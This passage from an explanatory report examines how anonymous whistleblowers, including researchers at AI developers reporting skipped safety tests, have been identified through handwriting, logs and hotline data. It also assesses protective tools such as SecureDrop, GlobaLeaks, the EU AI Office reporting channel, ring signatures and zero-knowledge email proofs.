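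Outram argues that many of those people might have matched equally well. Suppose one person in twenty has handwriting similar enough to produce this result, the true author certainly does, and each candidate was equally likely to be the author before the test. If the author must be one of the five people tested, the probability that Dr C is the author, given a match, is 1 / (1 + 4 × 0.05), or 83%. If the author could be any of the 201, the probability is 1 / (1 + 200 × 0.05), or 9%.

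Dr C hired her own expert, who examined more of her handwriting and concluded she had not written the envelope. The trust still pursued the accusation as part of a disciplinary case it had already opened against her. An outside investigator found it reasonable to believe she was the author, partly because she had kept pressing her concerns about Dr A. The trust dropped the case about 20 months after opening it. Outram does not believe Dr C wrote the letter, and nobody has established who did.

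The search did serious harm even though it failed. Dr C was on sick leave for months, and another suspect, fearing a false accusation, put their house up for sale. At a meeting in September 2019, doctors from several departments described being ignored or bullied, and most admitted they had generally kept such experiences to themselves. The health regulator lowered the hospital's rating from "Outstanding" to "Requires Improvement", citing staff who did not feel they could raise concerns without fear. BBC News' *West Suffolk Hospital* reported the chief executive's departure, which came before Outram's review appeared. The trust apologized to the staff and families affected.

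Before the anonymous letter, Dr C had sent the chair of the trust an email marked "In Confidence". Without asking her, the chair forwarded it to the chief executive, who used the resulting meeting to criticize her conduct. Staff who heard about this would have had good reason to leave their names off any later complaint.

An AI developer could run a similar search more easily. Its documents usually don't have paper labels, its staff mostly have their own accounts, and it could compare writing styles without asking for samples. The trust's worst mistake was treating earlier criticism as evidence of guilt, which better logs would not have prevented. Most of its non-executive directors, who were supposed to challenge its managers, did not know about the fingerprint requests until newspapers reported them.

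### Pipeline Trading

Pipeline Trading Systems ran a private stock-trading platform in New York. It told customers that it matched their orders with one another's, but an affiliate, Milstream, filled the vast majority of them. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Alternative Trading System Agrees to Settle Charges* (2011), Milstream also tried to predict what customers would trade and traded in the same direction elsewhere first. Pipeline paid $1 million to settle with the commission, and two executives paid $100,000 each. None admitted or denied the findings.

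Peter Earle, a former Milstream trader, went to the SEC as a confidential source after losing his job. In April 2012 The Wall Street Journal reported that an SEC lawyer had accidentally revealed his identity while questioning an executive who had supervised him. The lawyer showed the executive a notebook, and he or she recognized the handwriting. The executive reportedly told colleagues afterward, "Pete's the whistleblower," according to Compliance Week.

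The SEC denies that it exposed Earle. Brown's *The SEC and Whitleblowers* reproduces a letter from George Canellos, the head of the agency's New York office, who wrote that the lawyer had used the notebook deliberately, after discussing it with a supervisor. He said the SEC had obtained notes from all of Milstream's roughly six traders and had also shown the executive some of the other traders' notes, so the notebook did not reveal who was cooperating. He added that many executives already knew Earle had approached the agency, although the SEC had refused to confirm it.

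Canellos was defending his own office, and the public record does not show which account is right. If the executives already knew, the notebook could only have confirmed their belief. Mixing in other traders' notes was sensible, but it protects the source only if the executive thinks the regulator could have obtained every notebook without its owner's help. If Pipeline knew it had never handed over Earle's notebook, the handwriting would have pointed to him. Even a perfect mixture would have hidden him among only six people.

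In an earlier and clearer mistake, an SEC lawyer gave JPMorgan Chase's counsel non-public information about a whistleblower at the bank, according to a 2009 finding by the agency's inspector general reported in Compliance Week. The information later counted against the whistleblower in a legal action against the bank. Regulators can therefore disclose information carelessly despite their duty of confidentiality, and a manager could recognize a researcher's annotated memo as easily as a trader's notebook.

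### Reality Winner

Reality Winner, an American intelligence contractor, leaked a classified document to journalists. Leaking it was a crime, and her case differs from a hotline report, but it is useful because the court papers describe how investigators used ordinary office records to find her.

On 9 May 2017 Winner printed a top-secret report, only a few days old, about Russian attempts to interfere in the 2016 American election, and then mailed it to an online news outlet. According to Garrick (2017), in *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant*, the outlet gave a copy to the agency that had produced the report when it contacted the agency on 30 May about a forthcoming story. The pages appeared creased, which suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out of the building.

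The agency found from its records that six people had printed the report. It searched their desk computers, and only Winner's showed email contact with the news outlet. FBI agents went to her home on 3 June, four days after the outlet had contacted the agency, and she admitted sending the document.

Only Winner appeared in both records. They did not prove that she had sent anything, and Garrick does not describe the content of the emails, but her admission confirmed that she was the source. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Government Contractor Sentenced for Removing and Transmitting Classified Materials*, she received five years and three months in prison, followed by three years of supervised release.

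The news outlet made the search easier by sharing a copy of the document. Creases in the copy showed that someone had printed it, which led the agency to its printing records. A description of the contents would not have revealed this. Someone who receives a safety report could make the same mistake by sending the reporter's original attachment to the developer to ask whether it is genuine.

### Hunts that stay secret

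These cases became public only because Barclays told its regulators, West Suffolk staff went to health officials, a newspaper reported on Pipeline, and prosecutors charged Winner. An employer that identifies a reporter has little reason to announce it, and the reporter might never find out.

These four cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they cannot show how often reporters are identified. Barclays and West Suffolk both failed to find the author they were looking for, but successful searches may be easier to keep secret, particularly when they rely on logs that the employer already holds. On the other hand, the sample over-represents searches, because an anonymous report that gets a problem fixed without anyone looking for its author rarely makes the news. No cases at AI developers are known, but some may have happened without becoming public.

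Until the end of 2020, Barclays had to tell British regulators every year about any case in which it had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower, according to the Bank of England. It was the first such requirement for a regulated firm. A similar duty for AI developers would give regulators a count of the searches that companies admitted to, but it would miss any that managers carried out informally.

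| Case | Clue | Result | Link that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | Postage on the envelope | Author not found | The chief executive, a subject of the complaint, could direct the security team without Compliance knowing |
| West Suffolk | Access records, earlier criticism and handwriting | Author not found; the trust accused Dr C on weak evidence | Executives chose the suspects themselves, and nobody independent checked their reasoning |
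| Pipeline | Handwriting in a notebook | An executive reportedly named Earle; the SEC denies exposing him | The regulator showed a source's own notes to someone who knew the handwriting |
| Reality Winner | Printing records and email contact | Identified within four days | The news outlet gave the agency a copy of the document, and Winner had contacted the outlet from her work computer |

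## Hotline companies and what they keep about reporters

When an employer hires a hotline company, that company answers the phone and runs the reporting website, so the employer's managers never hear the reporter's voice and its IT staff do not control the server that receives the report. But the hotline company holds information that could identify the reporter, and the employer is its customer. Three large providers are NAVEX (United States), which sells EthicsPoint; EQS Group (Germany), which sells Integrity Line; and People Intouch (Netherlands), which sells SpeakUp.

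### From the call to the employer

If the researcher who noticed a skipped safety test phones a NAVEX hotline, an interviewer asks for the same information as the web form and types the answers into it, according to NAVEX's *Frequently asked questions*. An interpreter may also join the call, since NAVEX advertises two contact centers and 25,000 interpreters. Both are much less likely than a colleague to recognize the caller's voice. Because the interviewer chooses some of the words, the report may also hide the caller's style better than one the caller wrote.

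The researcher could instead type the report into NAVEX's website. Either way, they receive a random number called the "report key" and choose a password. NAVEX typically delivers the report in under a minute to people at the employer who handle that type of violation at that location. Some systems also alert recipients. A product from the law firm Littler, for example, sends authorized users a text message and an email whenever a report arrives.

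The researcher can later use the key and password to read and answer the employer's questions. Anyone who loses either one has to file a new report and mention the old one. Reporters who don't want to keep checking for questions can leave an email address. The accounting firm EY tells its staff that NAVEX keeps this address and leaves it out of the report EY receives.

People Intouch, which runs the SpeakUp hotline, transcribes voice messages, sends the employer only the text and deletes the audio automatically, according to its *Privacy Statement SpeakUp®*. EQS Group uses AI to transcribe recordings, translate reports from more than 80 languages and remove personal data, according to its *Whistleblowing Software for Secure Reporting and Case Management*. In its most expensive plan, a person also checks the removals and presumably has to see the original text.

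Hotline companies may keep a report after the case is closed. EQS Group's *The EQS Integrity Line whistleblowing hotline* describes daily backups that the company stores for several years. The British provider Safecall warns in its *Whistleblowing Data Privacy Policy* that some information may remain in its databases after a deletion request. Reports can also be reused. NAVEX (2026) anonymizes its customers' reports every year to publish industry benchmarks, and an article in Security Magazine describes two academics' analysis of anonymized NAVEX reports from 2004 to 2017.

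### What the providers disclose

The table compares the three companies' public documents, mainly NAVEX's *Privacy Statement* (September 2025), the EQS product page (last reviewed by EQS in May 2026) and SpeakUp's privacy statement (July 2022).

| | NAVEX | EQS Group | People Intouch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network addresses | May collect them automatically | Says it does not log them | Collects unspecified technical data, which it does not share with the employer |
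| Caller numbers | No information | No information | No information |
| Voice recordings | No information | Transcribes them; gives no deletion date | Transcribes them, then deletes them |
| Hidden data in uploaded files | No information | Offers "File Detox" without explaining it | No information |
| How long it keeps data | As long as the employer directs | Depends on settings and local law; backups last several years | Cookies for two hours, technical data as long as necessary; gives no period for reports |
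| Subcontractors | Names some, including Okta for logins and Fivetran for data management | Names none | Names none |
| Who controls the data | The employer | The employer configures the system | The employer |

NAVEX's statements about IP addresses are hard to reconcile. NAVEX (2013) told hotline reporters, in a policy it updated the following year, that it did not automatically collect personally identifying information from them. In undated answers to reporters' questions, it still assures them that it keeps no internal connection logs with IP addresses. Yet its 2025 privacy statement allows it to collect IP addresses from users of its applications. That statement also covers training software, which employees log in to by name, so NAVEX may treat hotline reporters differently. A cautious reporter should rely on the 2025 statement because it has a date, even though it is less reassuring.

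EQS makes the strongest claims, saying that it logs no IP addresses, takes no device fingerprints (combinations of settings that make a device recognizable), and can never access reports because it encrypts them. But its software also transcribes and translates reports, which requires processing them in readable form somewhere, and EQS does not explain how it does this without having access. EQS also uses a firewall to block suspicious traffic. Firewalls commonly record the IP addresses of connecting devices, and EQS does not specifically say that its firewall doesn't.

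None of the three explains what happens to a caller's phone number. In the United States, the owner of a toll-free number can usually see who called, even if the caller has blocked caller ID. NAVEX's *Data Privacy Transparency Report* (2022) lists phone numbers among the data the company might have to disclose under a legal demand, though the list covers all NAVEX products. If a reporter calls from a company phone, the hotline's number may also appear on the employer's bill.

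Providers also make exceptions for abuse. People Intouch may keep technical data longer after malicious activity, and NAVEX may disclose personal information while investigating abuse of its applications. These exceptions help with bomb threats, for example. But a detailed safety report may contain trade secrets, and an AI developer might also consider it abuse to send those through the hotline.

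### The employer as customer

Employers, not employees, choose and pay for the hotline company. NAVEX says that its customers decide what personal information it collects, uses, stores and deletes, and that it will follow their instructions unless the law prohibits this. The arrangement is similar at SpeakUp. Fifty5Blue's *F5B RTS Privacy Notice* (2026) tells staff that Fifty5Blue, which uses SpeakUp, is the data controller. Under European law, that is the organization that decides why and how to use personal data.

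Anonymous reporters have a hard time using their privacy rights because NAVEX forwards requests to see, change or delete hotline data to the employer. A researcher who asked NAVEX under their own name to delete a report could reveal to the employer that they had sent it.

Hotline companies have a commercial reason to protect reporters. EQS tells potential customers that employees who distrust a channel stay silent, so the company learns of problems later and at greater cost. EthicsPoint says it is "contractually committed not to pursue a reporter's identity". This promise is useful, but the contract is presumably with the employer, so a reporter might not be able to enforce it. The promise also does not appear to stop the employer from using the information it receives to look for the reporter.

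An employer can defeat anonymity, even unintentionally, through its choice of hotline settings, such as which fields are mandatory. NAVEX lists department and job location among the details its hotline may collect. In the invented example of fifteen people, Robin had a 50% chance of being the reporter. If the form requires the reporter to choose an office, and only Robin and four of the colleagues work in the one chosen, that chance rises to 14/18, or 78%. Choosing a false office would hide the reporter better, but it could send the report to the wrong investigator.

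Single sign-on, which lets staff use one company login for many services, can also expose reporters. EQS offers it for caseworkers and administrators, which does not affect reporters. But if an employer put the reporting form behind the same login, its login system could record who opened the form and when. An intranet link carries a similar risk. In an overview for a Louisiana state agency, NAVEX said customers can link to the reporting page from their internal site. If employees can find the link only there, the intranet's logs may show who clicked it shortly before a report arrived. NAVEX suggests that reporters who are uneasy about their work computer use one outside the company.

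Recipients of instant alerts learn almost exactly when the reporter submitted a report. A manager who gets a text message at 9:41 p.m. can check who is online, or remember who has just left a call. Routing rules can also send a report to the wrong people. NAVEX says it designed its system so that people implicated in a report cannot see it, but this may not work if the report describes a decision without naming who made it. EQS advertises that its software can immediately escalate "senior issues" to the appropriate leadership. If the issue is that senior leaders ignored a failed safety test, a badly configured rule could send the report to them.

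### Breaches and disclosures

In 2022 Italy's data protection authority fined a public hospital in Perugia and its software supplier, Isweb, €40,000 each over a whistleblowing system. According to a summary published by the European Data Protection Board, firewall logs had recorded connections to the reporting app, which made its users traceable. The hospital had not told employees how it processed their data, and it had mishandled the login for reading reports when a new manager took over. Isweb had no proper agreement with the company that hosted its service. The summary does not mention anyone using the logs to find a reporter.

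A much larger failure involved P3 Global Intel, an American company that runs tip lines for police, schools and the military. Like an employer hotline, it gives people a case number and password and passes their reports to a customer. In March 2026 Straight Arrow News' *Millions of ‘anonymous’ crime tips exposed in massive Crime Stoppers hack* described more than 8.3 million records that hackers had taken from the company. The records included tips, case numbers and passwords in plain text, and messages between tipsters and the people handling their reports.

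The hackers also exposed a confidential page for P3's customers about capturing tipsters' IP addresses. P3 switches this feature off by default. If a customer turns it on, P3 stores the addresses for up to 90 days and may release them on formal request after serious misuse, such as a threat to someone's life. P3 told tipsters that their "anonymity is protected at all times", but they had no way of knowing whether the feature was on.

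P3's owner, Navigate360, later found that someone had copied files between 21 November 2025 and 5 March 2026. It noticed suspicious activity only around 18 March, according to EconoTimes' *Navigate360 Breach Involved 8.3 Million Records Across U.S., Canada* (2026). Toronto Crime Stoppers, one of P3's customers, says Navigate360 told customers that the intruder used login details stolen from a customer account. If so, one customer's stolen login may have exposed people who reported to many other customers.

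Journalists at the Canadian broadcaster CBC showed that the data could identify people. They reached more than a dozen tipsters and found personal information in about half of 1.5 million Canadian tips, according to Smalley's *Toronto crime tips org freezes operations after details of data breach* (2026). Crime Stoppers had urged people not to give their names. It also normally removed identifying details before passing tips to investigators, but P3 still held some of the originals, according to IntelFusions' *Toronto Crime Stoppers halts tips after vendor breach* (2026). An employer hotline that edits reports before delivery would have the same weakness if it kept the unedited versions.

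People who sent tips to Toronto's Crime Stoppers program waited months for an accurate warning about a data breach. Navigate360 told the program in April that its data was safe, and in June that it was not. The program stopped accepting tips in October, after CBC's report, and a week later CP24's *Privacy commissioner opens investigation into Crime Stoppers data breach* (2026) reported an official inquiry. In the United States, Senators Hassan and Banks (2026) had asked Navigate360 in April whether tips were fully anonymous, how many of its employees could see identifying information, and whether it had ever shared that information with law enforcement. Employees could usefully ask the same questions about a workplace hotline.

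No theft of this kind from a large employer hotline company appears to have been widely reported. That is only mildly reassuring, because a provider that loses data may tell only the employer, and it cannot contact anonymous reporters who left no address and never log in again.

### Which AI developers use an outside hotline

OpenAI very probably uses EQS's product, Integrity Line, though its policy does not name EQS. OpenAI's reporting channel has the same name as the product, and the web address in the policy is on the domain that EQS uses for it. OpenAI says it has no way to access metadata that would identify a reporter, which is consistent with EQS's claim that it does not log IP addresses. The accounting firm PwC audits Integrity Line every year against a data protection standard, but EQS does not say whether PwC tested the claim about IP addresses.

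The policy also contains a short internal link that appears to lead to the Integrity Line. Such links usually work only on a company's own network or devices, where the employer may log each click. Staff can avoid that risk by entering the public address on a personal device. OpenAI also accepts spoken reports, but its policy does not cover what happens to recordings or phone numbers.

Less is known about other developers. *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, includes four companies' answers about anonymity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they protected anonymous reporters with technical measures. xAI said its policy allowed anonymous reports but did not specify any technical measures. None of the four named a hotline company in its answers. The answers are the companies' own descriptions of their policies,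 and three of the four had not published those policies in full.

An outside hotline protects an AI researcher mainly because the employer cannot search the hotline's logs as easily as its own. The protection is strongest if the hotline company refuses to hand over connection data or never collects it. But using an outside company also gives hackers, subcontractors and courts another place to look for identifying data. A well-configured outside line is still probably safer than a web form on the employer's servers, because the employer has the strongest motive to identify the reporter and the most other information to combine with the logs.

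Even a well-configured hotline sends the employer the facts in a report, often within a minute, and on a small team those facts may be enough to identify the reporter.

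## Anonymous submission software and proofs of employment

A hotline company can store a reporter's network address only if its server receives it. SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks, two free, open-source programs for taking anonymous reports, let reporters connect through Tor, which hides their address from the server.

Tor is a network of relays that hides which computer is connecting to which website. Tor Browser encrypts each message in several layers and sends it through a chain of relays. Each relay can remove only one layer, so no single relay has access to both the message's origin and its destination. A website can also run inside the network as an "onion service", which people can visit without revealing their IP addresses to it.

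### SecureDrop, step by step

More than 60 newsrooms use SecureDrop, according to the Tor Project, and other organizations can run it too. Suppose the researcher who noticed a skipped safety test wants to send one of them a memo about it. SecureDrop's *How To Submit* explains what the researcher does, and SecureDrop's overview of the system explains what happens at the other end:

1. The researcher opens the organization's onion address in Tor Browser, and the site generates a random codename. This replaces a username and password, and the researcher should memorize it.
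2. The researcher types a message or uploads a file of up to 500 MB. The server encrypts it on arrival, using a public key. Only the matching private key can decrypt it, and the organization keeps that key off the server.
3. A journalist downloads the encrypted file, carries it on a USB stick to a laptop that never goes online, and decrypts it there. If the file contains malware, the malware has no connection through which to send anything out.
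4. The journalist writes a reply. The researcher later logs in with the codename to read it and can answer in the same way.

According to SecureDrop's current documentation, newer installations replace the offline laptop with the SecureDrop Workstation, a single laptop that opens submissions in isolated environments without internet access.

The codename is a pseudonym. According to the Tor Project's *Tor at the Heart*, journalists see a different, unrelated codename, and the system groups everything a source sends under it. A researcher who uses the same codename to report a second problem therefore links the two reports. According to SecureDrop's threat model, anyone who finds a written copy of the source's codename can also write as the source and read any replies the source hasn't deleted.

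### GlobaLeaks, step by step

GlobaLeaks is meant for companies and human rights groups as well as the media, so its administrators can change much more of it. They write the questionnaire, choose who receives the answers, and decide whether reporters have to use Tor. Under GlobaLeaks' threat model, someone who uses an ordinary browser is not anonymous, because third parties might log their IP address.

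When the researcher submits the form, the server gives them a random 16-digit receipt number. It looks like a phone number, which makes it easier to hide. According to GlobaLeaks' *Encryption protocol*, the server creates a pair of keys for the report and encrypts the report with the public one. It then makes a copy of the private key for each recipient, who needs their own password to unlock it. The receipt number unlocks another copy for the researcher, who can return to read questions and answer them.

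This would suit the right-to-warn letter's demand for three recipients, because a board member, a regulator and an independent organization could each have an account and receive the same report at the same time. But the server creates the keys and handles the report before encrypting it. If the AI developer ran the server, its administrators could alter the software to copy reports as they arrived.

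GlobaLeaks has an optional key escrow feature, which gives administrators a key that can unlock other users' accounts. The project recommends it as protection against lost passwords, but advises against it where only the recipients should be able to read reports. A company that turned it on could give its IT staff access to complaints about the company.

The questionnaire can prompt a reporter for details that make a report easier to investigate, such as which model and which test it concerns. Like a hotline's form, it can also expose the reporter by requiring an answer that only a few people could give. SecureDrop has only a message box and a file upload, so the source chooses which details to include.

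### Logs, hidden data and upkeep

| | SecureDrop | GlobaLeaks |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Tor only | Tor, or an ordinary browser if the administrator allows it |
| Logging | Keeps the date and time of each source's newest message, but no IP addresses or browser details | Avoids logging data that could identify a reporter |
| Hidden data in files | The journalist removes it after receiving the file | The recipient may remove it before sharing the file |
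| Deletion | Journalists delete reports themselves | Automatic after 90 days, unless the administrator changes this |
| Upkeep | Two servers, a firewall and at least one special laptop | A server that needs frequent updates |

According to GlobaLeaks' *Application security*, the software limits how many reports can come from one IP address in an hour. The server must therefore keep some count by address, at least briefly, although a reporter who uses Tor doesn't reveal their own address. Other equipment can keep logs that neither program controls, as the firewall did at the Italian hospital that regulators fined in 2022.

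By default, neither program removes metadata from a file before the recipient gets it. GlobaLeaks keeps it because it may be evidence, and advises recipients to give outsiders a printed copy instead of the file. That advice protects a reporter from outsiders but not from the recipient. If the researcher uploads a memo whose metadata names them as its last editor, and the recipient is the company's compliance team, the company has their name. The researcher could type out the important passage instead, but the recipient would have less reason to believe it.

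Both projects publish outside security audits. The most recent audit of SecureDrop as a whole was by 7ASecurity (2024). The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *SecureDrop completes sixth security audit* reports that it found three vulnerabilities, none worse than medium severity, and that the developers fixed all of them. The audit also pointed out weaknesses that would arise if a journalist were malicious or an attacker had taken over their account. The 2026 review by X41 D-Sec covered only the journalist's laptop, not the server or the website that sources use.

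GlobaLeaks' *Security audits* lists seven audits between 2013 and 2024. In an eighth, in June 2026, the security firm ISGroup used language models to review the project's entire code and had people check every suspected flaw. *What Can an Attacker Find With an LLM?* (Ongaro and Fiorillo, 2026) reports 29 confirmed vulnerabilities and 12 confirmed ways to overload the server. One of the two most serious flaws let anyone with access to a recipient's logged-in session, for example on a borrowed laptop, change the password without knowing the old one. Other flaws affected anonymity more directly. A recipient could recover an attachment that the system was supposed to mask, or choose a display name that made them look like a different recipient.

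GlobaLeaks (2026) reports that it fixed all the confirmed vulnerabilities, starting with a version released on 24 June. ISGroup did not check the fixes. The 29 vulnerabilities don't show that GlobaLeaks is less secure than SecureDrop, since the models read its code more exhaustively than human auditors usually can. But running the models cost only about $3,140, so an attacker could afford to do the same.

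Any organization that runs this software therefore has to keep it up to date. GlobaLeaks went from version 5.0.94 to 5.0.99 in two months, and an operator that ignored those updates would still have the flaws that ISGroup made public. SecureDrop takes more work to set up. Its hardware costs about $2,200 to $2,400, and its developers recommend allowing at least a week to install and test it, plus at least a day to train journalists. It also needs an administrator who knows Linux. Organizations cannot share one installation, because a court could then order its operator to hand over data without the others knowing. A small non-profit that wanted to receive AI safety reports might find all this difficult.

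### SecureDrop's new protocol

Sources who use SecureDrop today have to trust its server, because the server encrypts their submissions only after receiving them. X41 D-Sec raised this in its review, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Security audit of new SecureDrop Inbox completed* attributes it to the system's basic design, which a new protocol is meant to change.

The protocol by Berra and colleagues encrypts a message before it leaves the source's browser. Sources can also collect replies without identifying themselves to the server, and their devices don't have to store anything between visits. Someone who obtains a message cannot use the encryption to prove who wrote it. The encryption combines a conventional method with one designed to resist quantum computers. In tests, the protocol ran fast enough for use in a browser.

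A browser normally gets its encryption code from the same server the source is trying not to trust, so a hacked server could send altered code that copies the message before encrypting it. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *SecureDrop looking back at 2025* (2025) describes WEBCAT, a project intended to let browsers check that code before running it. The foundation planned to start building the protocol into SecureDrop in 2026.

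### What the software cannot hide

Neither program changes a report's facts or writing style, so in the invented example of fifteen people, the probability that Robin is the reporter stays at 50% with either one. According to GlobaLeaks' threat model, the software cannot protect someone whose submission shows that they were its "unique owner or recent viewer".

Using Tor can also give a reporter away. Someone who monitors a network can see that a computer is using Tor, and may be able to learn this from logs long afterward, according to SecureDrop's *Before you submit*. In December 2013, a Harvard student emailed bomb threats through Tor over the university's wireless network. Tor hid where the emails came from, but Harvard's records showed that the student had used Tor in the hours before they arrived. The student confessed when interviewed by the FBI.

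At an AI developer, Tor may be even more conspicuous. If 1% of the 3,000 staff in the invented example had used it on a work laptop in the month before the report, the security team would have a list of about 30 names, many of them probably people who study online threats. But if the reporter is on the list, there is only a 13% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁴) that at least one of the other fourteen people on the project is also on it.

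BBC News' *A guide to using SecureDrop* therefore tells sources not to use their employer's network or hardware, or even their home network, and suggests the wi-fi at a library or café instead. A personal laptop will still contain traces of Tor Browser, though these don't normally show which sites its owner visited. An employer would have difficulty getting that laptop, but police might not.

Another approach is to make contacting a journalist look like ordinary activity. The University of Cambridge and the Guardian built one such system, *CoverDrop*, into the newspaper's app. Every copy of the app sends cover traffic that hides real messages from sources, so someone watching the network can tell only that a person has a news app. It would not help a source whose employer records the phone's screen.

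### The European AI Office's reporting tool

Employees of AI developers can also report to a public authority through an anonymous channel specifically for them. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, launched its tool on 24 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Office launches whistleblower tool to report AI Act breaches*. The tool is open to people with a professional connection to a provider. Such people include employees, contractors, shareholders and managers, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026).

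The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* promises that people can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents, and use a secure inbox to follow the case and answer questions without giving their names. It also commits the AI Office to "a high standard of confidentiality" and to documented procedures to protect identities. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission as guaranteeing "the highest level" of confidentiality through certified encryption.

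Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a report, but the operator may still be able to tell where it came from. The Commission's description of the tool does not cover IP addresses or Tor. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* gives a web address for the tool on the same domain that EQS Group uses for its Integrity Line hotlines. The AI Office therefore appears to use the same commercial product as OpenAI's internal line. If so, people who report to the regulator to avoid their employer's hotline may still be relying on the company that supplies it.

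A researcher also has to choose the right form. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which handles complaints from the general public, requires a name and contact details.

The AI Office cannot easily check whether an anonymous reporter has a professional connection to a provider. A competitor, a prankster or an angry customer could fill in the same form. An internal document would help show that the reporter is an insider, but it might also identify them.

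### Ring signatures

A cryptographic method lets people prove they belong to a group without revealing which member they are. Rivest, Shamir and Tauman introduced it in *How to Leak a Secret* (2001), using the example of a cabinet member who wants to tell a journalist something about the prime minister. The journalist has to know that the story comes from a cabinet member, but not which one.

Their method, the ring signature, uses public and private keys. A person's public key defines a calculation that turns any number into another number. Anyone can do the calculation, but only the person with the private key can start from a chosen result and find a number that produces it.

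Suppose Robin, Sam, Ana, Ben and Chloe all work on the same project and have all published public keys. Sam wants to sign a report as one of the five:

1. Sam's software converts the text of the report into a number, for example 42. Changing the text would change the number.
2. For each of the other four, the software picks a random number and puts it through that person's public key. The results are 17 for Robin, 80 for Ana, 5 for Ben and 61 for Chloe, which add up to 163.
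3. The rule is that all five results must add up to a number ending in 42. Sam's result therefore has to be 79, because 163 + 79 = 242.
4. Sam uses the private key to find a number that gives 79, then sends the report with the five names and the five starting numbers.

The recipient puts each starting number through the matching public key, gets 17, 79, 80, 5 and 61, and checks that the total ends in 42. This shows that someone with one of the five private keys signed this exact text, because a forger without a private key could not have made the last result fit.

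The recipient cannot tell whose result came last. If Robin had signed, Robin's software might have randomly picked the number that gives 79 for Sam, and Robin would then have had to work backward from 17. Any five results that satisfy the rule are equally likely no matter who signed, so more computing power doesn't help. Even an employer that seized all five private keys could not identify the signer from the signature. Real ring signatures use a more complicated rule than addition, and numbers hundreds of digits long so that nobody can guess one that fits.

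Sam doesn't need permission from the other four, who may never learn that their names are on the report. This makes the method easy to use, but it can hurt an uninvolved colleague. The investigator in the invented example considers Robin fourteen times as likely to be the reporter as any quiet colleague. With these five names, Robin's probability rises from 50% to 14/18, or 78%, while Sam's is 5.6%. If Sam had chosen another quiet colleague instead of Robin, each of the five would have a 20% probability, so including Robin protects Sam by putting more suspicion on Robin.

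### Group signatures

Group signatures, which Chaum and van Heyst proposed in 1991, add a manager who enrolls the members and can reveal who signed. The recipient checks each signature against one public key for the whole group and learns only that some member signed.

The manager's power to unmask signers could deter employees from leaking trade secrets through a reporting channel, the abuse that Saunders worried about. But the manager could also identify an honest reporter, who has only the manager's promise of confidentiality. An employer should not hold this power. An independent organization could, though someone might pressure it or take it to court. Some schemes divide the power so that, for example, three of five organizations have to agree before anyone can unmask a signer.

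Group signatures also require people to enroll. If only twenty employees join a group whose purpose is to report safety concerns, the membership list is a short list of suspects. Enrolling every employee on their first day would avoid this.

### Proving that you have a company email address

Most employees have no published key, but nearly all have a company email address. A zero-knowledge proof convinces another person that a statement is true without giving them any other information. An employee can use one to show that they have a company address without revealing which address it is.

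When someone sends an email from work, the company's mail server normally attaches a digital signature, using a system called DKIM, which helps other mail providers detect forgeries. The signature covers the sender's address, and anyone can look up the public key needed to check it. A researcher could take an old, unrelated email they sent to a friend from work and give it to software on their own computer. The software produces a proof that they have an email with the company's valid signature, from an address at that company, without revealing the address or the email. The software also ties the proof to the text of the report, so nobody can attach it to a different one. The open-source project ZK Email publishes tools for building such proofs.

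The researcher could then be anyone with a company address, about 3,000 people in the invented example, none of whom had to enroll. An old email proves only that the reporter worked there when they sent it, and they may have left since. A recent email would be better evidence, but sending one just before the report adds an entry to the company's mail logs.

### Where these proofs fall short

In the invented example, proving membership of a group of 3,000 does not make the reporter easier to identify, because the facts in the report have already narrowed the list to fifteen people. A ring of five would narrow it further. Reporters should therefore prove that they belong to the largest group that is still useful to the recipient, and rely on the facts in the report to show that they know the subject.

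Ring signatures also depend on keys that already exist. Engineers often have public keys for logging in to code repositories, and some of those keys can be used in a ring. Policy staff and contractors may have none. If Sam asked colleagues to create keys for a ring, they would remember the request when a report appeared.

An employer that issues the keys can interfere in several ways. It could record each use of a private key on a company laptop. It could invent staff and publish keys for them, so that a ring of fifty contained only five real people. It could also give each employee a slightly different list of keys, so that anyone who used their whole list could be identified from the names on it, even if the cryptography is sound. Employees can detect such differences by comparing their lists with a copy published by an outside organization. For email proofs, the company holds the key that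 signs its mail, so it could discredit a reporting channel by producing a false "employee" report that the recipient could not distinguish from a real one.

Perfect anonymity makes it hard to count reporters, which an independent organization would need to do before making the kind of announcement Saunders hoped for. With an ordinary ring signature, five reports might come from five employees or from one employee who signed five times.

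Cryptographers solve this with linkable ring signatures, which add a tag calculated from the signer's private key. Two reports with the same tag come from the same person. But anyone who obtains Sam's private key can recalculate the tag and show that Sam signed. The tag also links Sam's reports to each other. Calculating a separate tag for each topic limits this linking to reports on the same topic, and a recipient can still count the people who reported on each one.

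If the tag in an email proof is just a scrambled version of the reporter's address, the employer could identify the reporter even though nobody can unscramble the tag. It has a list of all 3,000 addresses and could scramble each one until it found a match. A safe tag has to include a secret that the employer doesn't know, and someone has to make sure that each employee gets only one.

None of these methods shows that a report is true. They could have established whether the second anonymous letter to Barclays came from employees, as claimed, but not whether the bank had hired its executive properly.

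### Whether a channel can work without trusting anyone

Users of all these systems have to trust somebody. Tor's users trust the relays in their chain not to work together, and SecureDrop's sources trust the organization that runs the server. In *Anonymous Whistleblowing over Authenticated Channels* (2022), Agrikola, Couteau and Maier asked whether a reporter could stay anonymous without relying on trusted parties like these.

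The researchers imagined people who communicate only in the open, so that everyone can see who sent what. One of them hides a report in their own messages, while the others send only random data. Anyone who collects all the messages should be able to recover the report but not tell who sent it. The researchers called this "anonymous transfer".

They proved that it cannot be done to the standard cryptographers usually demand, in which the report almost certainly arrives and an attacker has practically no chance of learning who sent it. This is roughly because the reporter's messages must gradually make the report easier to recover, which random data doesn't do on average. An attacker can replay the exchange with one person's later messages replaced by random ones, and identify the reporter as the person whose messages affect whether the report comes through.

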